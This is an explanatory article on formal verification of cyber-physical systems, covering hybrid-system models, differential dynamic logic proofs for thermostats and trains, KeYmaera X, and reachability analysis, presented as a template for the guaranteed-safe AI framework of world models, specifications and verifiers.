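# Plant, controller and specification in verified cyber-physical systems, and their use as a template for guaranteed-safe AI

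## What are a plant, a controller and a specification, and how does guaranteed-safe AI use them?

In a cyber-physical system, such as a train with automatic braking or an insulin pump, software senses and steers a physical process. Engineers who need high assurance about such a system write mathematical models of the physical process, called the plant, and of the software, called the controller. They also state a property that must always hold, called the specification. They then try to prove that the controller, acting on the plant, can never violate the specification, which is called formal verification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same arrangement for AI systems, with the plant replaced by a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings.

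The term "cyber-physical system" comes from Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation, according to Lee and Seshia (2010). Their textbook on embedded computing attributes the difficulty of these systems to feedback, because the computer changes the physical process, which in turn changes what the computer does next. Timing also matters in a way it does not on a desktop, since a brake command that arrives late is a wrong command. The glossary entry *cyber physical systems* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists human components alongside the digital and physical ones.

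### A thermostat

A thermostat is small enough to show all the parts. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, models one with a single variable, x, the room's temperature. With the heater off, the temperature changes at the rate x′ = −0.1x, so the room cools towards zero degrees. With the heater on, the rate is x′ = 5 − 0.1x, and the room warms towards 50. At the start, the heater is off and the room is at 20 degrees. The heater may switch on once the temperature falls below 19, and must switch on by 18. It may switch off once the temperature rises above 21, and must switch off by 22.

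The two equations are the plant and the switching rules are the controller. The specification is that the temperature stays between 18 and 22 degrees. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) uses the same kind of aim, with a lower and an upper limit, for its own thermostat. The plant and controller together form a hybrid system, a mathematical model that mixes continuous motion with discrete switches. Alur and colleagues describe such a system as "a discrete program with an analog environment".

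Henzinger's rules don't specify exactly when the heater switches on. It may come on anywhere between 19 and 18 degrees, and the model assigns no probabilities within that range. This is nondeterminism, and it lets engineers represent what they don't know, such as how a sticky relay will behave or, in an example from Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), what the car in front will do. A proof then has to cover every possibility.

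For the thermostat, that proof is short. The temperature starts inside the band. While the heater is off, the room can only cool, so it cannot go above 22, and the heater comes on at 18 at the latest. While the heater is on, a room below 50 degrees can only warm, so it cannot drop below 18, and the heater goes off at 22 at the latest. Switching the heater does not itself change the temperature. The temperature therefore stays inside the band however many times the heater switches.

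### What a verification result claims

Platzer writes claims of this kind as P → [α]Q. P describes the permitted starting states, α is a program containing both the controller and the plant's differential equations, and Q is the property to be proved. The square brackets mean "after every run of", so the formula means that Q holds after every run of α that starts in a permitted state. In the thermostat example, P is "20 degrees, heater off", α alternates the controller's switching with the plant's physics any number of times, and Q is the temperature band. The formula belongs to differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for hybrid systems, and the program KeYmaera X checks proofs in it.

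A specification can be something other than a band. *HyLTL* (2013), which presents a logic for stating requirements on hybrid systems, requires its example thermostat to keep the temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, and also requires that whenever the heater goes on, it eventually goes off. The band is a safety property (something bad never happens), which is the most common kind of specification.

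Testing, simulation and proof support the claim about the band in different ways. A test runs a real thermostat in a real room and records what happens for, say, a week. A simulation solves the equations for chosen starting temperatures and switching moments. It can cover thousands of winters in an afternoon, but each run follows one trajectory, and the engineer can't try all of the infinitely many possible switching moments. A proof covers all of them, but it describes the equations rather than the room itself, and a week's test might reveal a draughty window that the equations omit.

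Suppose someone opens the window and the room loses heat three times as fast, so that the 0.1 in the equations becomes 0.3. The heater comes on at 18 degrees, as the rules require, and stays on, but the room still cools towards 16.7 degrees. On a hot July day the room gets warmer than the band allows, which the equations don't account for because they assume that an unheated room always cools. The proof is still correct in both cases, but the room has left the operating envelope, the range of conditions under which the model's assumptions are meant to hold.

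A water tank example in Alur and colleagues' paper shows how tight this dependence can be. The water level rises by one inch a second when the pump is on and falls by two when it is off. A monitor must keep the level between 1 and 12 inches, but each command takes two seconds to act, so the monitor signals the pump to turn off at 10 inches and on at 5. During the delay, the level rises from 10 to exactly 12, or falls from 5 to exactly 1. Alur and colleagues prove that the level stays within its limits in their model, but if the delay were two and a half seconds, the water would rise to 12.5 inches and later fall to zero.

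Platzer makes the same point with a verified model of a bouncing ball, stored as bouncing-ball.kyx. If someone renames the file car.kyx and proves it again, no car becomes safer. The model isn't accurate even for balls, because Platzer's proof assumes, for simplicity, that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The proof shows that the controller works safely in the model, but Platzer treats it as a separate task to show that the model suitably captures all the real behaviour.

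### The definition of guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues begin from the limits of testing. AI developers look for dangerous behaviour largely through evaluations and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke it. Such work finds faults but cannot show that none remain. Their example is ChatGPT, which went through months of evaluation and whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. They do allow that testing can yield numbers. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same, which they may not if other drivers grow more aggressive around such cars. (Even the "probably" is generous. If failures strike independently at a constant rate, a car that fails exactly once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance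 of a clean million.)

They therefore want guarantees that rest on an explicit model. By their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system is one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce. The definition sets three conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine.
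- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximates them.

Over-approximating means working with a set that contains everything the system can really do and possibly more. An engineer who does not know how draughty the room is could replace the thermostat's 0.1 with "any value from 0 to 0.27, changing from moment to moment". The new model includes many rooms that do not exist. The temperature still stays within the band in every room the model includes, because at 18 degrees the heater supplies at least as much heat as any of them can lose. If the engineer has the range right, the real room is one of them, so it is safe too.

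That makes "if feasible" an important qualification. Over-approximation lets a theorem about equations apply to a room that nobody has measured exactly. If the world model is only a best estimate, the guarantee holds for the estimate, but the actual world may behave in ways it leaves out.

An appendix states the definition formally. A policy π, representing the AI system, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution represents uncertainty that the modeller can quantify, and returning a set of them lets the model also represent uncertainty that the modeller can't quantify. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. A verifier V computes or estimates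 that number, and the system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in some permissible set.

If time is divided into steps, the thermostat is a special case of this scheme. The model returns the set of temperatures that could come next, ψ is 1 if no behaviour leaves the band and 0 otherwise, and the only permissible value of ψ is 1. The general scheme is less strict. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof that the system always meets its specification, a sound upper bound on the probability that it fails, or, where neither is available, an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. They rank verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which provides a proof concise enough for people to read and check. They place strong guarantees at level 8 and above, while red-teaming and standard test suites rank near the bottom.

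### Matching the parts

| Verified cyber-physical system | In the thermostat | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Two equations for the room's temperature | World model |
| Controller | Rules for switching the heater | AI system |
| Safety property | Temperature stays between 18 and 22 degrees | Safety specification |
| Prover | The argument by cases | Verifier |

The resemblance is not a coincidence, since Sanjit Seshia co-wrote both the textbook on embedded computing and the guaranteed-safe AI paper. Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that the paper's three components are new, and they trace them back as far as the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon described in 1961. They also cite control engineering as a precedent, noting that engineers have written adequate world models by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable, as with controllers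 for aircraft and self-driving cars. They call writing safety specifications "routine in automated controller design".

The verifier corresponds closely to the prover, at least when the verifier produces a formal proof. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so people need to trust only the checker. Platzer reports that the part of KeYmaera X on which the soundness of its proofs depends has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that checking a formal proof takes a few hundred lines.

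The match is weaker for the controller. The thermostat's switching rules appear in the proof itself, but nobody can write the billions of learned numbers inside a large AI model into a proof that way. Guaranteed-safe AI does not require this: developers may produce the AI by any method, and it may remain uninterpretable, as long as the verifier and the world model can establish that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification. Platzer describes a similar approach in control engineering, which wraps a machine-learned controller in a verified "sandbox" that checks and corrects its actions. For the thermostat, this would be a simple verified switch that turns the heater on at 18 degrees whatever the learned controller commands.

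The two columns differ most in the specification and the world model. One application that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification is to reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. Another is an AI that diagnoses patients, which needs a model of the human body, and a third would stabilise the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that engineers may be unable to write accurate enough models by hand for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Machine learning or another automatic method would then have to supply the model, and they grade the ways of creating a model by how much safety each would give.

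Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI respond to the worry about accuracy by saying that a world model should include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. In the simplest case, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved the system safe in the model for n steps, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, and 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but using it requires a value for ε, and it is hard to see how anyone would get one for a model of an economy.

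Researchers are still working on the missing models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision of AI agents that interact with their environment to learn models that are predictive and open to formal analysis.

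Engineers have some thirty years of experience with the plants and controllers in the first column, including proofs about trains, aircraft systems and medical devices. How much of that experience still applies when the controller is a general-purpose AI and the plant includes people and institutions?

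## How is a controller proved safe against a model of the physics?

The thermostat was easy to prove safe because the temperature changes direction as soon as the heater switches. A train, however, takes kilometres to stop. Once it is about to pass the end of its permitted track, no command can stop it in time, so a proof has to show that the controller always brakes early enough.

André Platzer developed the logic dL for problems of this kind, in publications from 2007 onwards. It extends dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt introduced in 1976 for reasoning about ordinary programs, by allowing differential equations inside the program. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) uses a car approaching a stoplight as an example. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) solves the corresponding problem for trains, covering both the simplest version, in which the train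 has to stop, and the case where it may pass a point at reduced speed.

### The shape of the theorem

For a controller and its plant, the formula P → [α]Q usually takes this form:

init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe

| Symbol | How to read it | For the train |
|---|---|---|
| init → | If this holds at the start, then | The train is slow enough to stop in time |
| [ … ] | after every run of | |
| ctrl | what the controller may do | Choose an acceleration |
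| ; | followed by | |
| plant | the physics, as differential equations | Move for a short time |
| ∗ | repeated any number of times, including none | |
| safe | this holds | The train has not passed the end point |

A run of the model can end at any moment within a cycle, so a property that holds "after every run" holds at every moment of the journey, not only when the controller acts.

The train has position z and speed v, and must not pass point m. Its brakes can slow it at a rate b, it can accelerate at up to A, and its controller acts at least once every ε seconds. In dL, the two halves of the model are:

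- ctrl: (?ok; a := ∗; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)) ∪ a := −b
- plant: t := 0; {z′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The sign ∪ separates two options, and a question mark introduces a test. If the condition "ok" holds, the controller may pick any acceleration a between full braking and full power. It may always brake fully. In the plant, the position changes at the rate v and the speed at the rate a, while a clock t counts up from zero. The conditions after the & sign require that the train never rolls backwards and that the controller gets another turn within ε seconds.

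The model does not specify which acceleration the controller picks when several are allowed. This nondeterminism, like the thermostat's, makes the theorem more useful because the proof applies to any controller whose choices stay within ctrl, whether it is designed to save energy or minimise delays.

It remains to find "ok" and "init", and both come from the stopping distance.

### How much room does the train need?

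A train braking at b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). It stops before m if this distance is no more than m − z, which rearranges to

v² ≤ 2b(m − z).

A train travelling at 50 m/s (180 km/h) with b = 0.5 m/s² needs 100 seconds and 2,500 metres to stop. Platzer and Quesel proved that a fully braking train stays within its limit if and only if this inequality holds when the braking begins. The controller can therefore check whether braking now would keep the train within its limit all the way to a stop by comparing numbers that are already available.

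Acceleration needs more room, because the controller may not act again for ε seconds. In the worst case, the train accelerates at A for all of that time. It covers εv + Aε²/2, reaches the speed v + Aε, and then needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and collecting terms gives the condition "ok":

m − z ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With A = 0.5 m/s² and ε = 1 s, the train covers 50.25 metres in that second and reaches 50.5 m/s. It then needs 2,550.25 metres to stop, so it may accelerate only if at least 2,600.5 metres remain. Half of the extra 100.5 metres is the distance it covers while accelerating, and the other half is the added braking distance from the higher speed.

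Platzer and Quesel derived the condition in the logic, rather than from this explanation, by working out when the train can accelerate and still be able to stop. They remark that the condition is not obvious from the model, although it can be explained in retrospect. They also showed that it is sharp, meaning that if the controller uses any smaller margin, there is a situation in which the train overshoots.

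### The three steps of the proof

A journey may have any number of control cycles, so nobody can check them one at a time. The proof instead uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true. For a candidate invariant J, dL's rule for loops requires three things:

1. init implies J.
2. If J holds before a cycle, it holds after every run of that cycle.
3. J implies safe.

The invariant has to exclude states in which the train has not yet passed m but can no longer stop in time. The braking inequality v² ≤ 2b(m − z) excludes them. The safety property itself, z ≤ m, does not, so it can hold at the start of a control cycle and fail by the end. For example, a train that is ten metres short of m and moving at 50 m/s satisfies z ≤ m but will pass m.

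With that choice, the invariant holds at the start because init requires the inequality, along with v ≥ 0, A ≥ 0, b > 0 and ε > 0. The inequality also implies safety. Since v² is never negative, neither is 2b(m − z), and since b is positive, z cannot exceed m.

Most of the work is showing that the inequality still holds after a cycle. To do this, one uses the axioms of dL to break the program into pieces. To prove a property of a choice between two options, one proves it for both. A test becomes an assumption, and an assignment becomes a substitution. This leaves one case for each of the controller's options.

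Suppose that the controller brakes. After t seconds, the train's speed is v − bt and its position is z + vt − bt²/2. The inequality for this new state is

(v − bt)² ≤ 2b(m − z − vt + bt²/2).

Multiplied out, both sides contain −2bvt + b²t². These terms cancel and leave v² ≤ 2b(m − z), which held before the cycle.

Now suppose that "ok" holds and the controller picks some acceleration a. The same calculation shows that after t seconds the train can still stop in time if

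m − z ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(at²/2 + vt).

The factor a/b + 1 is not negative, because a is at least −b, and the distance in the other bracket grows with both a and t. The right-hand side is therefore largest when a = A and t = ε, where the inequality is the condition "ok". The train can still stop, so the invariant still holds, which completes the proof.

The theorem holds for every positive b and ε and every A ≥ 0, so it applies to both heavy freight trains and fast passenger trains. Platzer and Quesel contrast this with model checkers, which explore the states a system can reach and need concrete numbers for most of these parameters.

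### Equations without a usable solution

The braking case relied on a polynomial formula for the train's position at time t. Most differential equations have no polynomial solution. Some have no solution that can be written as a formula, and others have solutions containing exponentials or sines. dL reduces questions about a system to arithmetic with addition and multiplication, which doesn't include those functions.

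With differential invariants, the prover compares rates of change and doesn't need to solve the differential equations. In the braking case, v² changes at the rate 2v × (−b) = −2bv, and the other side of the inequality, 2b(m − z), also changes at the rate −2bv. Because both sides change at the same rate, the inequality continues to hold if it holds at the start, and the prover doesn't need the algebra about t.

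The gain is larger when the exact solution is complicated. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives the example of a point that circles the origin, possibly drifting inwards, according to x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy, where u is never positive. Its exact path involves exponentials, sines and cosines. But its squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate 2u(x² + y²), which is never positive, so a point that starts at distance 1 stays within distance 1.

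Platzer and Quesel replaced the train's free choice of acceleration with a more realistic proportional-integral speed controller, which sets the acceleration from the current speed error and the accumulated past error. The controller's equations have no polynomial solution, so the proof required differential invariants.

Comparing rates sometimes fails to prove a property that is true. Suppose that x starts above zero and decays according to x′ = −x. It never reaches zero, but its rate of change alone can't show this, because x is always falling. The proof works if we add a variable that isn't in the model, which Platzer calls a differential ghost. This variable, y, grows according to y′ = y/2 and starts at a value that makes xy² = 1. The rate of change of xy² is −xy² + xy² = 0, so the product stays at 1 and x can't reach zero.

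Another remedy is the differential cut, in which the user proves an auxiliary fact and then assumes it in the main proof. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) uses one for a chemical reactor that must not overheat. The controller switches the reaction off if running it for another ε seconds could take the temperature over the limit. In this model, switching off stops the heating immediately, so there is no equivalent of a braking distance and the safety property is its own loop invariant. Within a cycle, though, the proof needs the auxiliary fact that the gap to the temperature limit exceeds whatever the rest of the cycle can add. In a more realistic version, the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, and the temperature grows exponentially. Bohrer bounds this growth from above with a polynomial, which holds only for a short time and so limits how long the controller may wait.

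Barrier certificates are another way to prove safety without solving the equations. A barrier certificate is a function B that is zero or negative in every permitted starting state and positive in every unsafe one. In a common version, B must also be decreasing as the system evolves wherever it equals zero. The system then can't reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise through zero first.

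Suppose the thermostat's heater stays on and the room may start at any temperature above 18 degrees, even 60. The temperature x changes at the rate 5 − 0.1x, so a room at 60 degrees cools towards 50. Because the temperature can fall, the simple comparison of rates can't establish that it stays above 18. With the barrier B = 18 − x, we only have to check the rate at 18 degrees. There the room warms at a rate of 3.2, so B falls and the room cannot cross the boundary. Ishii used a barrier argument for one step of a proof that a model vehicle can reach its next target point.

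Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one. Platzer reports that he and Yong Kiam Tan proved in 2018 that dL can prove every true invariant of a differential equation, and disprove every false one, if the invariant can be expressed in real arithmetic. But no program can find a proof for every true safety claim about hybrid systems. Mitsch and Platzer (2017) write in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* that human insight matters most in the search for invariants. For the train, the insight is that the stopping distance must fit into the remaining track, which an engineer who understands the train already knows.

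### KeYmaera X and what its users have to trust

Such proofs are easy to get wrong. Bohrer notes that many techniques in the reactor proofs had predecessors that turned out to be unsound, meaning they could "prove" false statements. Engineers therefore check each step with a program called a theorem prover. Platzer and Quesel built one called KeYmaera, and Fulton and colleagues presented its successor, KeYmaera X, in 2015.

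KeYmaera X confines the code that could let a false theorem through to a small kernel. Mitsch (2021), in *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X*, describes how it works. The kernel represents a partial proof as a conclusion with a list of subgoals still to prove. New proofs can start from only a few sources:

- the conjecture itself, listed as its own unproved subgoal;
- an axiom of dL;
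- a fact of real arithmetic that an outside solver has confirmed.

Everything else comes from combining these pieces under the kernel's rules, and a proof is finished when no subgoals remain.

The kernel is small largely because of how it handles axioms. One axiom is [?q]p ↔ (q → p), which means that p holds after the test q if and only if q implies p. The kernel stores this as an ordinary formula with the placeholders p and q. A single operation, uniform substitution, fills in placeholders and checks that the substitution is allowed. Older provers had separate code for each rule, with its own exceptions, and a mistake in any of it could make the prover unsound. According to *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016), the kernel is 2.5 per cent the size of KeYmaera's, although the two use different programming languages. The design also makes extensions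 easy. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) reports that adding the core of a related logic took four hours and about 300 lines of code.

Users usually build proofs with tactics, which are programs that combine many small steps, rather than applying axioms directly. One tactic splits a controller into its branches and stops when it reaches a loop or a differential equation. Another tries to find the entire proof. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a person on an upward escalator who sometimes steps down but must never fall off the bottom. If the user supplies the loop invariant, KeYmaera X finds the rest of the proof. Tactics lie outside the kernel, so a faulty one may waste time but can't create a false theorem.

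The arithmetic is a weaker point. After dL has dealt with the program and the equations, statements about real numbers remain, such as the inequalities for the train. Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide all such statements, though the computation needed grows steeply with the number of variables. KeYmaera X passes them to Mathematica or to Z3, a solver that decides logical formulas. Ishii used version 5.1.2 with the Wolfram Engine. The kernel accepts the solver's answer even if it is wrong, so users have to trust the solver, which may be a large commercial program, as well as the kernel. For some statements, the solver can supply evidence that others can check independently, but Platzer says that in practice this works only for problems of medium complexity.

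Researchers have also checked the rules of dL in two other provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. This is good evidence that the logic is sound, but it doesn't rule out a programming error in KeYmaera X or its solvers.

Isabelle/HOL is also an alternative to KeYmaera X. It is a general-purpose prover in which users have built up much of mathematics from a few basic principles. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents IsaVODEs, a framework for proving properties of hybrid systems in Isabelle. It supports the same division into controller and plant, and a version of differential invariants. Isabelle already had sines, exponentials and matrices, whereas KeYmaera X had to be extended to support such functions. IsaVODEs also differs in how it uses Mathematica, which supplies a candidate solution to a differential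 equation that Isabelle then certifies. Huerta y Munive and colleagues report that their framework performs at least as well as specialised provers on essential verification tasks.

### What the theorem leaves outside

As with the thermostat, the theorem holds only for the model, and a bad model can make the proof easier. Suppose an engineer forgets to include braking, so the controller's only option is to accelerate when "ok" holds. The theorem is still true, even though the train has no brakes, because dL discards any run in which the test fails, and the model therefore leaves out what the train would do next. Making braking available at every moment, without a test, prevents this.

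A train that never moves is safe too, so Platzer and Quesel also proved that their train can reach any point on the track if the track ahead becomes free.

Even when the model is sensible, the theorem assumes that the controller reads the position and speed exactly. Suppose the train is doing 50 m/s but its sensor reports 49, an error of two per cent. The test then allows acceleration with only 2,499.5 metres left, although the train needs 2,500 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately. If it accelerates for one more second, it stops 101 metres past m. Engineers can include measurement error in the model, but they then need a bound on that error.

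The values of b, A and ε also come from outside the proof. The proof covers every positive ε, but the controller has to use the right one. If the software assumes one second but once takes three, a train that began to accelerate with 2,600.5 metres left needs 2,804.5 metres to stop and overshoots by 204. A train can also overshoot if its brakes are weaker than specified on its data sheet.

The theorem also does not cover the code that runs on the train. A programmer may mistype the condition, and even a correct program rounds its numbers, while the proof assumes exact ones. Ishii examined the gap between model and software in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. Ishii proved safety for a simplified vehicle model, then checked whether recordings of the actual software, driving in simulation, met the model's assumptions. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, 84 per cent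 of the recorded stretches met the assumptions throughout in a simple simulator, and 77 per cent did in a more detailed one. All of those stretches ended with the vehicle at its target, as the model predicts. Ishii's proof does not apply to the rest. Some of them exceeded the model's acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s², with recorded values up to 2.5, although Ishii had set the controller to stay within 1.

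The specification can also be inadequate. For example, Huerta y Munive and colleagues prove that two aircraft never collide, but define a collision as a distance of exactly zero between them. Two airliners whose centres passed a metre apart would crash and still satisfy this specification.

Finally, the equations simplify the train's motion. In the model, the train is a point on a level track, and its brakes deliver the same force at every speed. Real trains go downhill, and their wheels slip on wet leaves. Platzer and Quesel extended their proof to allow for such disturbances by letting the actual acceleration differ from the commanded one by up to a fixed amount. The prover can't determine that amount, so someone has to find it another way.

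## How do reachability analysis and proof scale with dimension and nonlinearity?

The train's proof worked because we could guess an invariant from its stopping distance. Nobody can guess a comparable inequality for a circuit with ten thousand voltages and currents, but reachability analysis doesn't need one. A program computes the reachable set, or an over-approximation of it, and checks whether that set contains any unsafe states. The running time depends on the number of state variables (the dimension), how far the equations are from linear, and how uncertain the starting state is.

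### Pushing a set forward

The program advances in short time steps. In each one, it

1. applies the equations to the whole current set;
2. enlarges the result to cover approximation errors, disturbances and the motion between the start and end of the step;
3. intersects the set with the switching conditions, and starts a new set for each mode that the software may switch to;
4. checks whether any set overlaps the unsafe region.

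If there is no overlap before the time limit, the system is safe until then. An overlap may be a real danger, or it may lie in the part that the over-approximation added.

Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, use an example that is small enough to work by hand. A point circles the origin clockwise according to x′ = y and y′ = −x. It starts at x = −5, with y anywhere between 0 and 1, so the starting set is a vertical segment of length 1. One time step is an eighth of a turn, which moves (x, y) to

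(0.707(x + y), 0.707(y − x)).

The ends of the segment move to (−3.54, 3.54) and (−2.83, 4.24), and the reachable set is now the slanted segment between them.

Suppose the program stores every set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. The smallest box around the slanted segment measures 0.71 by 0.71, and the system can't reach almost any of the states in it. The next step rotates the whole box, and the program has to draw a new 1 by 1 box around the result. The box after that measures 1.41 by 1.41. After a full turn, the real set is again a segment of length 1, but the box measures 8 by 8. False alarms appear much sooner. In the first three steps x never exceeds 4.24, but the third box extends to 4.60, so the program can't rule out that x reaches 4.5.

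Zonotopes avoid this problem. A zonotope is the set of points that can be reached from a centre by moving along each of a list of vectors, called generators, forwards or backwards by up to the vector's length. The starting segment has centre (−5, 0.5) and one generator, (0, 0.5). The step takes the centre to (−3.18, 3.89) and the generator to (0.35, 0.35). These describe the slanted segment exactly, and further turns add no error.

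Disturbances still accumulate. If a disturbance can shift x and y by up to 0.1 each in every step, the zonotope gains two generators per step. After a full turn, the disturbances have added 0.97 to the uncertainty in x in either direction. With boxes, the total is 3.6, because each rotation also enlarges the uncertainty from earlier disturbances. The number of generators in the zonotope keeps growing, so programs limit it by merging some of them, which brings back some of the error.

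The program must also cover the motion between steps. The point moves along an arc that bulges up to 0.39 beyond the straight line between the step's start and end points. Steps one tenth as long reduce the bulge to 0.004, but the program must compute ten times as many.

Switching between modes is often harder to analyze than continuous motion, because the part of a zonotope that satisfies a switching condition is usually not a zonotope. In the annual ARCH-COMP competition, developers run verification programs on shared problems, including one in which a spacecraft approaching a target may have to abort. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), which covers linear systems, gives times for two programs on this problem. With the abort fixed at 120 minutes, CORA took 11 seconds and JuliaReach took 1.2 seconds. When the abort could come at any moment in four hours,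 CORA took 239 seconds and JuliaReach had no result.

Most of these computations cover a limited time, but some can be extended indefinitely. For a platoon of three vehicles that may lose communication, CORA enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by one per cent and checked that the system later re-entered this enlarged set. The analysis therefore covers all later times, much as an invariant would. The computation took 162 seconds.

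### A billion variables

Reachability analysis scales well for linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. Bak and colleagues analysed a linear system with a billion variables, each the temperature at one point of a 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 grid that models a block of material. Part of the block starts hot, at an uncertain temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and the task is to find the highest temperature that the centre can reach.

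The obvious method multiplies the starting state by a matrix that describes the effect of all the equations over time. Even with a million variables, this matrix has a trillion entries and fills 8 terabytes. Bak and colleagues avoid computing it. The heat problem has one uncertain starting temperature and one temperature of interest, so they need only one number per time step to relate the two. They obtain it by simulation, which is fast because each temperature depends directly only on its neighbours. The matrix of these dependencies is also symmetric, which saves a lot of memory. The paper gives two figures for the computation time, 13 hours and 30 hours.

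The extra variables make the model more accurate. The highest temperature at the centre is 0.0297 with 10 points along each edge and 0.0088 with 1,000. A proof about the coarse model would therefore be about a block whose centre gets more than three times as hot as in the finer model. This overestimate is safe if the danger is overheating, but not if the centre has to reach some minimum temperature.

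The record also depends on weaker guarantees. Bak and colleagues check safety only at the ends of time steps and use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They aim for errors below one in a million but do not bound them rigorously. In the 2026 competition, CORA took 20 minutes to analyze the same block with 125,000 variables, covering all the moments between steps. Neither program had a time for a million variables.

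Developers usually tune their programs for each problem, which ordinary users may not know how to do. The organisers therefore also generate random linear systems that the developers haven't seen, with unsafe regions placed close to the reachable set. CORA solved one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, while JuliaReach solved none with 500 or more.

### Nonlinear equations

If the equations contain squares, products or sines, the image of a box is curved. One remedy is to replace the equations with linear ones near the current set and add a bound on the difference. For x², the difference is at most w² on an interval that extends w to either side of its centre. Halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter, so programs often split a large starting set into pieces and analyse each one.

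Another option is to use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. The polynomial can follow curved shapes and keeps track of how the variables depend on each other.

Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, covering nonlinear systems, describe problems with between 2 and 15 state variables. One is a model of enzyme activity with seven variables, in which each starting value may vary by a fixed amount in either direction. These are the times in seconds:

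| Program | ±0.01 | ±0.05 | ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 | 99 | 299 |
| CORA | 9.3 | 17 | 248 |
| DynIbex | 12 | 29 | 1,820 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

At ±0.1, DynIbex had to split the starting set into 64 pieces. Splitting takes more computation as the dimension grows, because halving the range of every variable gives 128 pieces with 7 variables and about a million with 20. JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models, needed no splitting here, and its developers chose coarser settings for the larger sets. The choice of method can matter more than the size of the problem. For two coupled oscillators, JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds, while CORA took 571 seconds and had to split the starting set into 13 pieces.

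The largest problem is an electrical grid that has to recover from a brief loss of power. It has 15 state variables, linked by 27 further equations. Only CORA solved it, taking 299 seconds.

Hamilton–Jacobi methods don't need sets with simple shapes. The program lays a grid over the space of possible states and works backwards in time, solving a partial differential equation. The result is a number for each grid point, whose sign indicates whether the controller can keep the system safe from there, even against the worst disturbance. This works for strongly nonlinear equations and also yields a controller. But the grid needs a point for every combination of values. With 100 points per axis, 8 bytes per point and a computer that updates a billion points a second, the requirements are:

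| State variables | Grid points | Memory | Time for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes | 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million terabytes | 3,200 years |

The heated block has a grid too, but its points are places in the block, and each adds only one variable.

### Proof and the limits of computation

Proof in dL depends less on size and more on whether the system has a helpful structure. One of the competition's problems is a chemical reaction with the equations

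- x′ = −αx + βyz
- y′ = αx − βyz − γy²
- z′ = γy²

The task is to bound the total x + y + z after 40 units of time. For three choices of the constants, the reachability programs took between 25 seconds and 107 minutes each. KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds and covered every choice of the constants at once. The right-hand sides of the differential equations add up to zero, so the total never changes, and one differential invariant proves this.

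The enzyme model has no such shortcut. KeYmaera X needed 23 million proof steps to cover the first 0.1 time units of the required 20.

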